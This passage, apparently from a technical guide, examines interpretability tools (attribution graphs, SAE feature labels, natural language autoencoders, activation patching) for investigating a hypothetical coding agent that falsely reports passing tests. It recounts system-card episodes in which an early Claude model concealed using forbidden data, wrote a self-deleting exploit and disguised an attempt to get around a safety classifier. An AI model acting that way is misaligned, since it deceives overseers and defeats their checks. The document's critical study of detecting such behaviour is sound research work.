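Testing an old transcoder on ordinary prompts would have revealed nothing wrong with it, and checking only completeness would have revealed little even on the affected prompt. Engineers should therefore compute the replacement score on the incident transcript itself. *Circuit-Diff* tested deliberate edits to single facts, so it doesn't show how much damage ordinary further training does.

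### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses, not proofs, and test those hypotheses by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they pushed the features for the final 6 in the opposite direction, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the hypothesis that the paths are separate. But the same change to the features for the final 9 gave 91, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

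*Circuit Tracing* reports a broader test on 20 prompts, which removed each feature in turn and measured how other features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of this agreement is probably built in. The paper acknowledges that, with attention frozen, direct effects of one feature on another are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the intervention adds the same patterns through the same fixed weights from which the edge was calculated. Effects further along the graph are more informative. If the graph contains the chain A → B → C → "pass" and the engineer suppresses A, she learns little from seeing B fall, but more from seeing C and "pass" fall too.

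One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original model shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially inaccurate. The case studies were also relatively lenient tests, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features at once, often had to push them to negative values to affect the output, and typically reported the layer where the effect was largest. The evidence supports their graphs more as rough accounts of which groups of features matter than as accounts of each step.

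### What frozen attention hides

The obvious next word after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" is "Sally". The attribution graph for Haiku shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but it omits the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked option B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

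The perturbation tests can't expose the gap because they keep attention frozen too. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can cause a behaviour. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active unless something suppresses them, and the model can hallucinate when a familiar name suppresses them. If the coding agent normally has a feature that stops it from reporting tests it hasn't run, it may have made the false report because that feature was inactive.

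Suppose the transcript contains yesterday's log, with the line "12 tests passed", and the engineer's graph shows a strong path from that line to the false report. She still doesn't know why the agent used yesterday's log instead of noticing that there was none for today. She could rerun the original model with the old log's date made more prominent, with the line deleted, and with a note that no tests ran today. The model would form new attention patterns in each rerun, so the reruns can reveal effects that the graph and its perturbation tests exclude.

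## Feature labels that say the wrong thing

An incident report labels each attribution graph node or dictionary feature with a few words of English. A separate procedure generates these labels, and it can produce wrong ones even when the dictionary is good and the graph traces the right path.

### How a feature gets its label

As in the comparisons with random baselines, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a label for it. A second model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict which new passages activate the feature. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the label's score.

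A feature's strongest activations can be a poor guide to its weaker ones. Suppose a feature responds strongly to betrayal in novels and weakly to instructions for resetting passwords. Its label will be "betrayal", but in a coding agent's transcripts it will mostly be responding weakly to password instructions. Newer procedures therefore sample more widely. Delisle and Tan gave the labelling model up to ten of the top passages and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes texts on which the feature is inactive, and its scorer has to predict how active the feature is, not just whether it is active.

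The scoring step favours labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature activates only on lies in spy novels, but its label is "deception". The scorer reads 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. It gets the first 50 right because they all involve deception. If one random passage in 100 involves other kinds of deception, the scorer makes an average of half an error on the other 50. The label scores about 99.5%, although it wrongly predicts that the feature activates on every lie outside spy novels.

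Delisle and Tan added a harder test, in which the inactive passages activate a different feature with a similar direction. If 40 of those 50 passages involved deception, the same label would score only 60%. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) addresses overly broad labels by instructing the judging model to reject vague ones such as "important words" and to give no credit for naming the topic of the whole sentence. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the test data that could let a scorer do well without using the label.

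### One label on two kinds of text

A label can be accurate for general text and wrong for agent transcripts, even if the feature responds to each kind of passage the same way in both. If we treat the feature as a detector for what its label describes, its precision is the share of passages it activates on that fit the label, and its recall is the share of passages fitting the label that it activates on. In an invented example, a feature labelled "deception" activates on 80% of fiction about lying, 30% of text about computer security, and 25% of passages in which the writer is actually deceiving someone.

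| Kind of passage | Number in general text | Active | Number in agent transcripts | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction about lying | 400 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer security | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Real deception | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99,460 | 0 | 8,960 | 0 |

In general text, 330 of the 360 passages that activate the feature concern deception, so the label has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.75 (330/440). In agent transcripts, only 10 of the 310 passages that activate it concern deception, so precision falls to 0.03 and recall to 0.25. Precision is also 0.03 in general text if only real deception counts, because just 10 of the 360 passages involve real deception rather than stories about it.

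How strongly an active feature suggests deception depends on which honest passages the engineer uses for comparison. In the agent transcripts, the feature activates on 25% of deceptive passages but only 3% of honest ones, so its activity multiplies the odds of deception by about eight. But if the coding agent was fixing a login system, she should compare its report with honest passages about security. The feature activates on 30% of those, so its activity gives her no reason to suspect deception.

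### Checking labels against neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. The researchers generated sentences that fitted each label and collected sentences that activated each neuron.

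They used the label to predict when the neuron would activate, so their precision and recall are swapped compared with the example above. Their precision of 0.64 means 64% of the sentences that fitted a label activated its neuron, and their recall of 0.50 means half of the sentences that activated a neuron fitted its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia.

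Among these 300 labels, higher-scoring labels were not more accurate. Each original score came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", five random passages will expose the error only about 0.5% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model used. In one task, the model had to name a country's capital, and they replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from a prompt about a different country. If those neurons carried the location, the model should then name the other country's capital. Across the tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random ones, except on a task about numbers. Neurons selected because their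 activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the labels had missed neurons that influenced the model's answers.

These results concern single neurons, so the figures don't apply to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Gemma Scope features have an average sensitivity of at least 0.85, which is much better than 0.64. But an average can hide systematic errors on certain texts.

### Feature absorption

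A feature's label can be wrong because of feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope feature that activated on most of the tested words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

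Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the model's answer when it had to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took out the feature's "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to represent this was inactive.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns such features. Let p and s be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and s is the direction for the word "short". The activation for "short" contains s + p. Two features, one for each direction, would reproduce this sum with strengths 1 and 1, for a total of 2. One feature with the direction (s + p)/√2 reproduces it equally well at strength √2, about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

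An SAE can make this saving whenever one concept implies another. In an artificial test, Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE four known features to recover. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one other feature clearly dominates, and *SAEBench* (2025) found that several features often share the absorbed part. The original measure also relied on removing features, which limited it to the earlier layers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that measures each feature's contribution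 directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which are closer to the subjects of incident reports.

A phishing email is always deceptive, so a "phishing" feature could absorb "deception". Both labels would then mislead the engineer. The "deception" feature would be inactive on phishing emails, and the label "phishing" would omit the information about deception that the feature also carries. A labelling model that is given only passages on which a feature is active can't identify the exceptions, where the label applies but the feature is inactive.

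### Sources of failure across 16,384 features

A label can be wrong because the labelling model missed a pattern, or because the feature has no single meaning to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to separate these causes and applied it to a Gemma-2-9B dictionary of 16,384 features. Three language models supplied labels for each feature, and one of them also scored the labels. Three interpretability experts then each sorted a sample of features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the whole dictionary.

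| Diagnosis | Features, across the three experts |
|---|---|
| The labels match the feature's activity | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| The labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 to 1,187 |
| The labels miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

In one arbitrary split, a feature for words beginning with "sta" seemed to leave out "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right until an expert compared the two.

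If nearly half the features have no coherent pattern, better labelling can't solve the problem. But the totals are uncertain, because each expert classified only 85 to 106 features by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 features that one of them had classified with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifiers' judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and the three experts' combined judgements scored 0.62. A feature that looks incoherent in 20 passages may still have a pattern that people don't recognise.

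The comparison gives better evidence about the scores. A rule that used scores and other automatic measures instead of human judgement recognised only 10% of the incoherent features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. An engineer who trusts labels with high scores will accept many features that have no single meaning. One of the experts wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature activated. With such a tool, the engineer could also test her "deception" feature on honest reports by the coding agent.

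### The concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and seemed to hide it. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an accidentally overbroad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and chose a confidence interval that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". In another, it exploited a configuration file to edit files without permission and made the exploit delete itself. In a third, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous permissions setting, and the model tried to get around the block while disguising the attempt.

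Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The card infers that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their output and written reasoning left this ambiguous. That inference depends on four premises:

- The features were active while the model was covering up what it had done.
- Their labels are accurate for coding transcripts.
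- The features represented the model's own intent, and not the topic of the text or suspicious content in it.
- The model could draw on this information when it chose what to do, as awareness would seem to require.

The card documents the activity in detail. As evidence for the labels, it shows the texts that most activate each feature and the output words the feature promotes, but its account of the episodes doesn't report the labels' precision or recall. All the features come from one SAE trained on one snapshot of the model, while the analyses covered several early versions.

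Whether the features represented intent is harder to establish, because features for the topic or for suspicious content would also have been active. Other texts could tell the three possibilities apart:

| What the model writes | If the feature represents intent | If it represents the topic | If it represents suspicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-deleting exploit, with reasoning about how to avoid suspicion | Active | Active | Active |
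| A history of how spies concealed messages | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A self-deleting script that the user openly asked for | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A knowingly false figure, in ordinary words | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

When Anthropic used features to monitor training, it guarded against mistaking topic for intent by discarding groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. But the card describes this filter for training transcripts, and the two cover-ups it analyses most closely came from internal coding sessions.

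In the database episode, no concerning features were active when the model wrote an overly broad search, but features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. This is good evidence that the search was an accident and that the features weren't active throughout the session. It doesn't show whether the features reflected the model's intent or the topic or suspicious content of the text, because the text also changed when the answer appeared, and the model later wrote about how its answer would look.

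The blocked permissions case is better evidence against the topic explanation, because features for secrecy and evasion were active even though the text didn't mention concealment. But the model was writing a workaround for a check, and the features may have responded to that. Anthropic concludes that they tracked the circumvention and not a belief that it was wrong, partly because generated descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. A model can know that it is deceiving someone and still think this is justified, but the analysis of this case supports awareness of deception less strongly than the card's summary implies.

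The card reports no steering test of the concealment features in the cover-up episodes, so it doesn't establish that they influenced what the model did. It does report a steering test of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", in an episode where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening the feature led the model to use ordinary methods, and strengthening it led the model to refuse, so both changes reduced the search. The feature can affect behaviour, but a reader could not have predicted how from the label alone. Anthropic used random directions as a control when it steered against the model's awareness of being tested, but reports no such control for the concealment features.

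In the database episode, Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, because the model wrote down its reason for choosing the interval. The features add little to that evidence. They would matter more for the self-deleting exploit, because the model gave an innocent reason for the deletion, to keep later file comparisons clean. But that transcript was full of exploit code, so it is especially hard to tell whether the features responded to intent or to suspicious content. Several related features were active together, which is weak confirmation if they all responded to the same code.

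Anthropic could ask the same version of the model to write a similar script for a user who openly requests one. If the concealment features were just as active as in the original episode, they would be poor evidence of intent. If they were much less active, the case for intent would be stronger, and Anthropic could then rerun the original episode with those features suppressed to see whether the model disclosed what it had done.

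## Tools that describe activations in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns each activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English, without a dictionary or feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Anthropic has used it to audit new Claude models before release. If the engineer ran an NLA on the word "pass" in the coding agent's message, she might read that the assistant knows the tests never ran and wants to reassure the user. She could copy that explanation straight into her incident report even though it might be false.

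### Two models and a round trip

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an instruction to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes the description. The reconstructor produces an activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

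The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

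Claude saw the text but never the activations, so its summaries were guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Claude's summaries read like reports of a model's thoughts, and this style persisted through later training, which is partly why an NLA's output can read the same way.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward does not measure whether the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser describes the activation at "pass" as a report on 12 tests when the transcript mentions 40. If the reconstructor produces the same vector for either number, both descriptions get the same reward, so the reward does not train the verbaliser to avoid the false one.

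A true and informative description can also fail to reduce reconstruction error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description.

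*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify an activation. A false description can also identify something, as when "the man with the gin and tonic" picks out the right guest at a party even though his glass holds water.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. The test also assumes that the NLA's original description was true.

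In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The real share is probably higher, since the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto concludes that the gist of a description accounts for most of the reconstruction score, and that many of its specific facts are not in the activation.

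The two models could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on artificial data. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded wording. Full-scale NLAs are less concerning, because reconstruction became only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French.

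### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim the NLA made about the text. Claims about themes were true much more often than specific claims. A later summary by other researchers puts the rates at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false specific claims usually fitted the text's theme. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real collection of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Other false claims had no apparent connection to the text, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of an invented quotation.

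A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several of a text's last ten tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA output for themes and repeated claims. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking a single claim.

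Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis. A reader would still have learned that the text was about somebody's real name. Another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

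The two groups report different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. These results may not conflict, because Lek and colleagues' index also counts writing defects, which both groups saw increase, and the two studies used different models and judges.

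Changes to the training help somewhat. Lek and colleagues replaced the reward with one that depends on the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which cut unsupported assertions for Gemma-3-12B from 78% to 61%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for verifiably true claims. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it only in a short final phase improved accuracy without much loss elsewhere. Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen content readable by a probe. Developers have to choose that content before the incident, and applying the method to a finished model requires further training.

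All these error rates are for claims about the text, which a judge can check. An incident report is more likely to quote a claim about the model, such as "the assistant hopes the user won't check". Lek and colleagues would count that claim as unsupported even if it were true. Nobody has measured how often such claims are false.

### An NLA that started from false descriptions

If the reward favoured true descriptions, training should correct a bad warm start. In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B but asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the NLA's claims on 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit.

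| Measure | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were still false. The researchers call such claims "implausible" because they could check the claims only against the text, not against the model's computation.

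They suggest two explanations. First, a few true fragments may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last words of a snippet correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary systematically with the text. If passages about textiles regularly lead to claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn that "fishing villages" means textiles.

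Training removed material that carried no information. When the researchers added a sentence calling for Carthage's destruction to every summary, it disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps. A bias that varies with the text could be harder to remove. For example, if Claude's summaries often mentioned deception when a command failed, those mentions would help identify activations from failed commands, and the reward might preserve them.

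The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration for the same model. Even the normal NLA made far more false claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the 99.3% figure is weak evidence about the best current tools. The experiment does show that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate description.

### Activation oracles

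An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The engineer could ask one whether the coding agent knew that the tests had not run. But the question itself suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question also changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected reference in its output is better evidence than an oracle's "yes".

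An oracle can also infer the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text, which anyone reading the transcript could also do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion. The paper also says that a common training set may reward guessing, because many of the questions in it are hard to answer from activations. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model described a film and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were wrong, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

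A negative answer from an oracle is weak evidence too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can fail to put particular concepts into words even when those concepts are present in the activations.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

The best defence of NLAs is that their descriptions contain information that is hard to get from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text than Qwen3-8B did from the descriptions, so the advantage depends on who reads the transcript.

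Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that resembles the coding agent case. Qwen3-8B had to look up facts with a broken tool, and they kept the transcripts in which the model invented a result and didn't admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts gave a false alarm. The detection rate varied too much between training runs for them to use it to compare versions of the NLA.

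Both tests support claims about what is present in the activations, but the evidence on causes is less encouraging. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark sometimes pointed to a wrong option, and a judge used the NLA's descriptions to decide whether the mark had caused an error. Neither longer training nor a better recipe improved the judge's performance much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An investigator can test this directly by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

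Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got causal evidence in a toy setting. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. They caution that the original behaviour was brittle and didn't seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

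### Russian answers to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Descriptions of activations from before the word "vodka" already referred to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

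In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the NLA's descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply long before the model wrote in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was naming foreign languages at random.

Because the references appeared so early, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They later found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence because they formed the hypothesis before finding the data, which might not have fit it. Anthropic's summary goes further and says that the data caused the behaviour. The paper does not describe retraining the model without those examples, which would test that claim directly.

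### A tool result that the model ignored

In a second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The graph also showed that the model's reply drew on both its early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early answer. This is useful confirmation because the graph relies on SAE features, not the verbaliser's prose.

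The NLA's text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing fits that reading, but they used the graph to test only the arithmetic, so the NLA's text is the only evidence for the statement about deception.

The two cases support different parts of an explanation:

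| Claim | Russian answers | Ignored tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Supported by the comparison with other languages | Supported by the features for 91 |
| Meaning | Uncertain: a belief about the user, or just the language of the coming reply | Fairly clear for the number, uncertain for deception |
| Use | Not traced | Supported by the attribution graph |
| Cause | "Vodka" was unnecessary, but nobody removed the representation of Russian | Estimated by the graph, with no rerun that removed the early answer |
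| Origin | Supported by the matching training data, without retraining | Not investigated |

In both cases the NLA supplied a good hypothesis, but most of the evidence for it came from other sources. Investigators would have found it hard to think of asking an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

The engineer could use an NLA in the same way, but she couldn't read its output for the whole transcript. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so a 40,000-token transcript would produce 20 million tokens of description. If she reads only the descriptions from the false report, she may find references to deception and miss whatever led the agent to skip the tests. She should choose her positions in advance, include the point where the agent stopped working on the bug, and read the matching positions in honest runs. If the descriptions mention reassuring the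 user just as often when the tests really passed, those mentions aren't evidence of a lie.

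## Interventions that seem to confirm a false explanation

Feature labels and NLA descriptions come from observing a network as it runs. If the coding agent's "deception" feature is active whenever the agent makes a false report, the feature's activity and the false report may both result from something else, such as a failed command earlier in the transcript. The engineer can test whether the feature causes the false reports by changing it while keeping the prompt and everything else before it the same. Any difference in the output must then come from her change.

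Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) points out that researchers know a network's complete causal structure, can read every value in it, and can intervene as often as they like. Most other sciences offer none of this. But the values have no obvious meaning, so an intervention shows only what one change does to the output. An incident report has to explain what produced the output when nobody had changed anything.

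### A patch that works through a silent unit

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect even if the patched direction plays no part in the normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a toy network that copies its input. From an input x, it computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then the output

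y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its input along the direction (1, 1, 0). She runs the network on 5 and on 1, which gives hidden values of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and patches that direction from the first run into the second. The patch replaces the part of (1, 0, 1) that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged:

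(1, 0, 1) + [(5 − 1)/√2] × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1).

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Patching h₃, the unit that actually carries the input, also gives 5, so she can't tell from the output which patch acted through the path the network normally uses.

The patch works because the patched direction combines h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ in h₁, and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, which is zero for every input when nothing is patched. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

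Real MLPs have many dimensions in which such combinations can occur. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 neuron values and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Earlier research had found that the model tracks which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect, to search that MLP for a direction carrying the name order. They did the same for the running total of activations after layer 8.

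The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above that it has reversed.

| What they patched | In the layer 8 MLP | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

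If the layer 8 MLP carried the name order, patching all of it should have worked about as well as patching one direction in it. Instead, patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. An investigator who saw only the 46.7% effect of patching one direction would wrongly report that the MLP carries the name order.

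The direction in the running total passed the same tests. It was also close (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction that the name-copying attention heads are most sensitive to. DAS can therefore find faithful directions as well as illusory ones. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the running total, where no earlier component can bypass the patch.

The same illusion occurred with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model give a different landmark's location, but the effect disappeared after removing the disconnected part of that direction or when patching the whole MLP. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

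### The reply from the developers of the search method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that good explanations fail the same test. In the toy network, changes along h₁ don't affect the output, and neither do changes along (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing the components along these two directions from the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. By this test, the direction of h₃ is also an illusion, even though it is the right one.

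The 20% depends on how the remainder is scaled. If the researcher first stretches it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. However, the remainder of the false direction, (1, 1, 0), points the same way and also gives 5 when stretched. Without stretching, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the right one. So the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output number.

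Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0) take the role of h₃. They base their argument on real models, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with other components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that the model gets right about 92% of the time. They interpret this low rate as a failed search. They add that the percentage reduction in preference can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% even though the model still chooses the same name. The experiment on facts fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have encoded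 nothing more general than "give the other answer".

That last criticism is strong, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested on new names and sentence templates. The low rate of changed answers also doesn't explain why one direction shifted the preference by almost half when the whole MLP did not. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components often share a task, and three such shifts together would change the answer.

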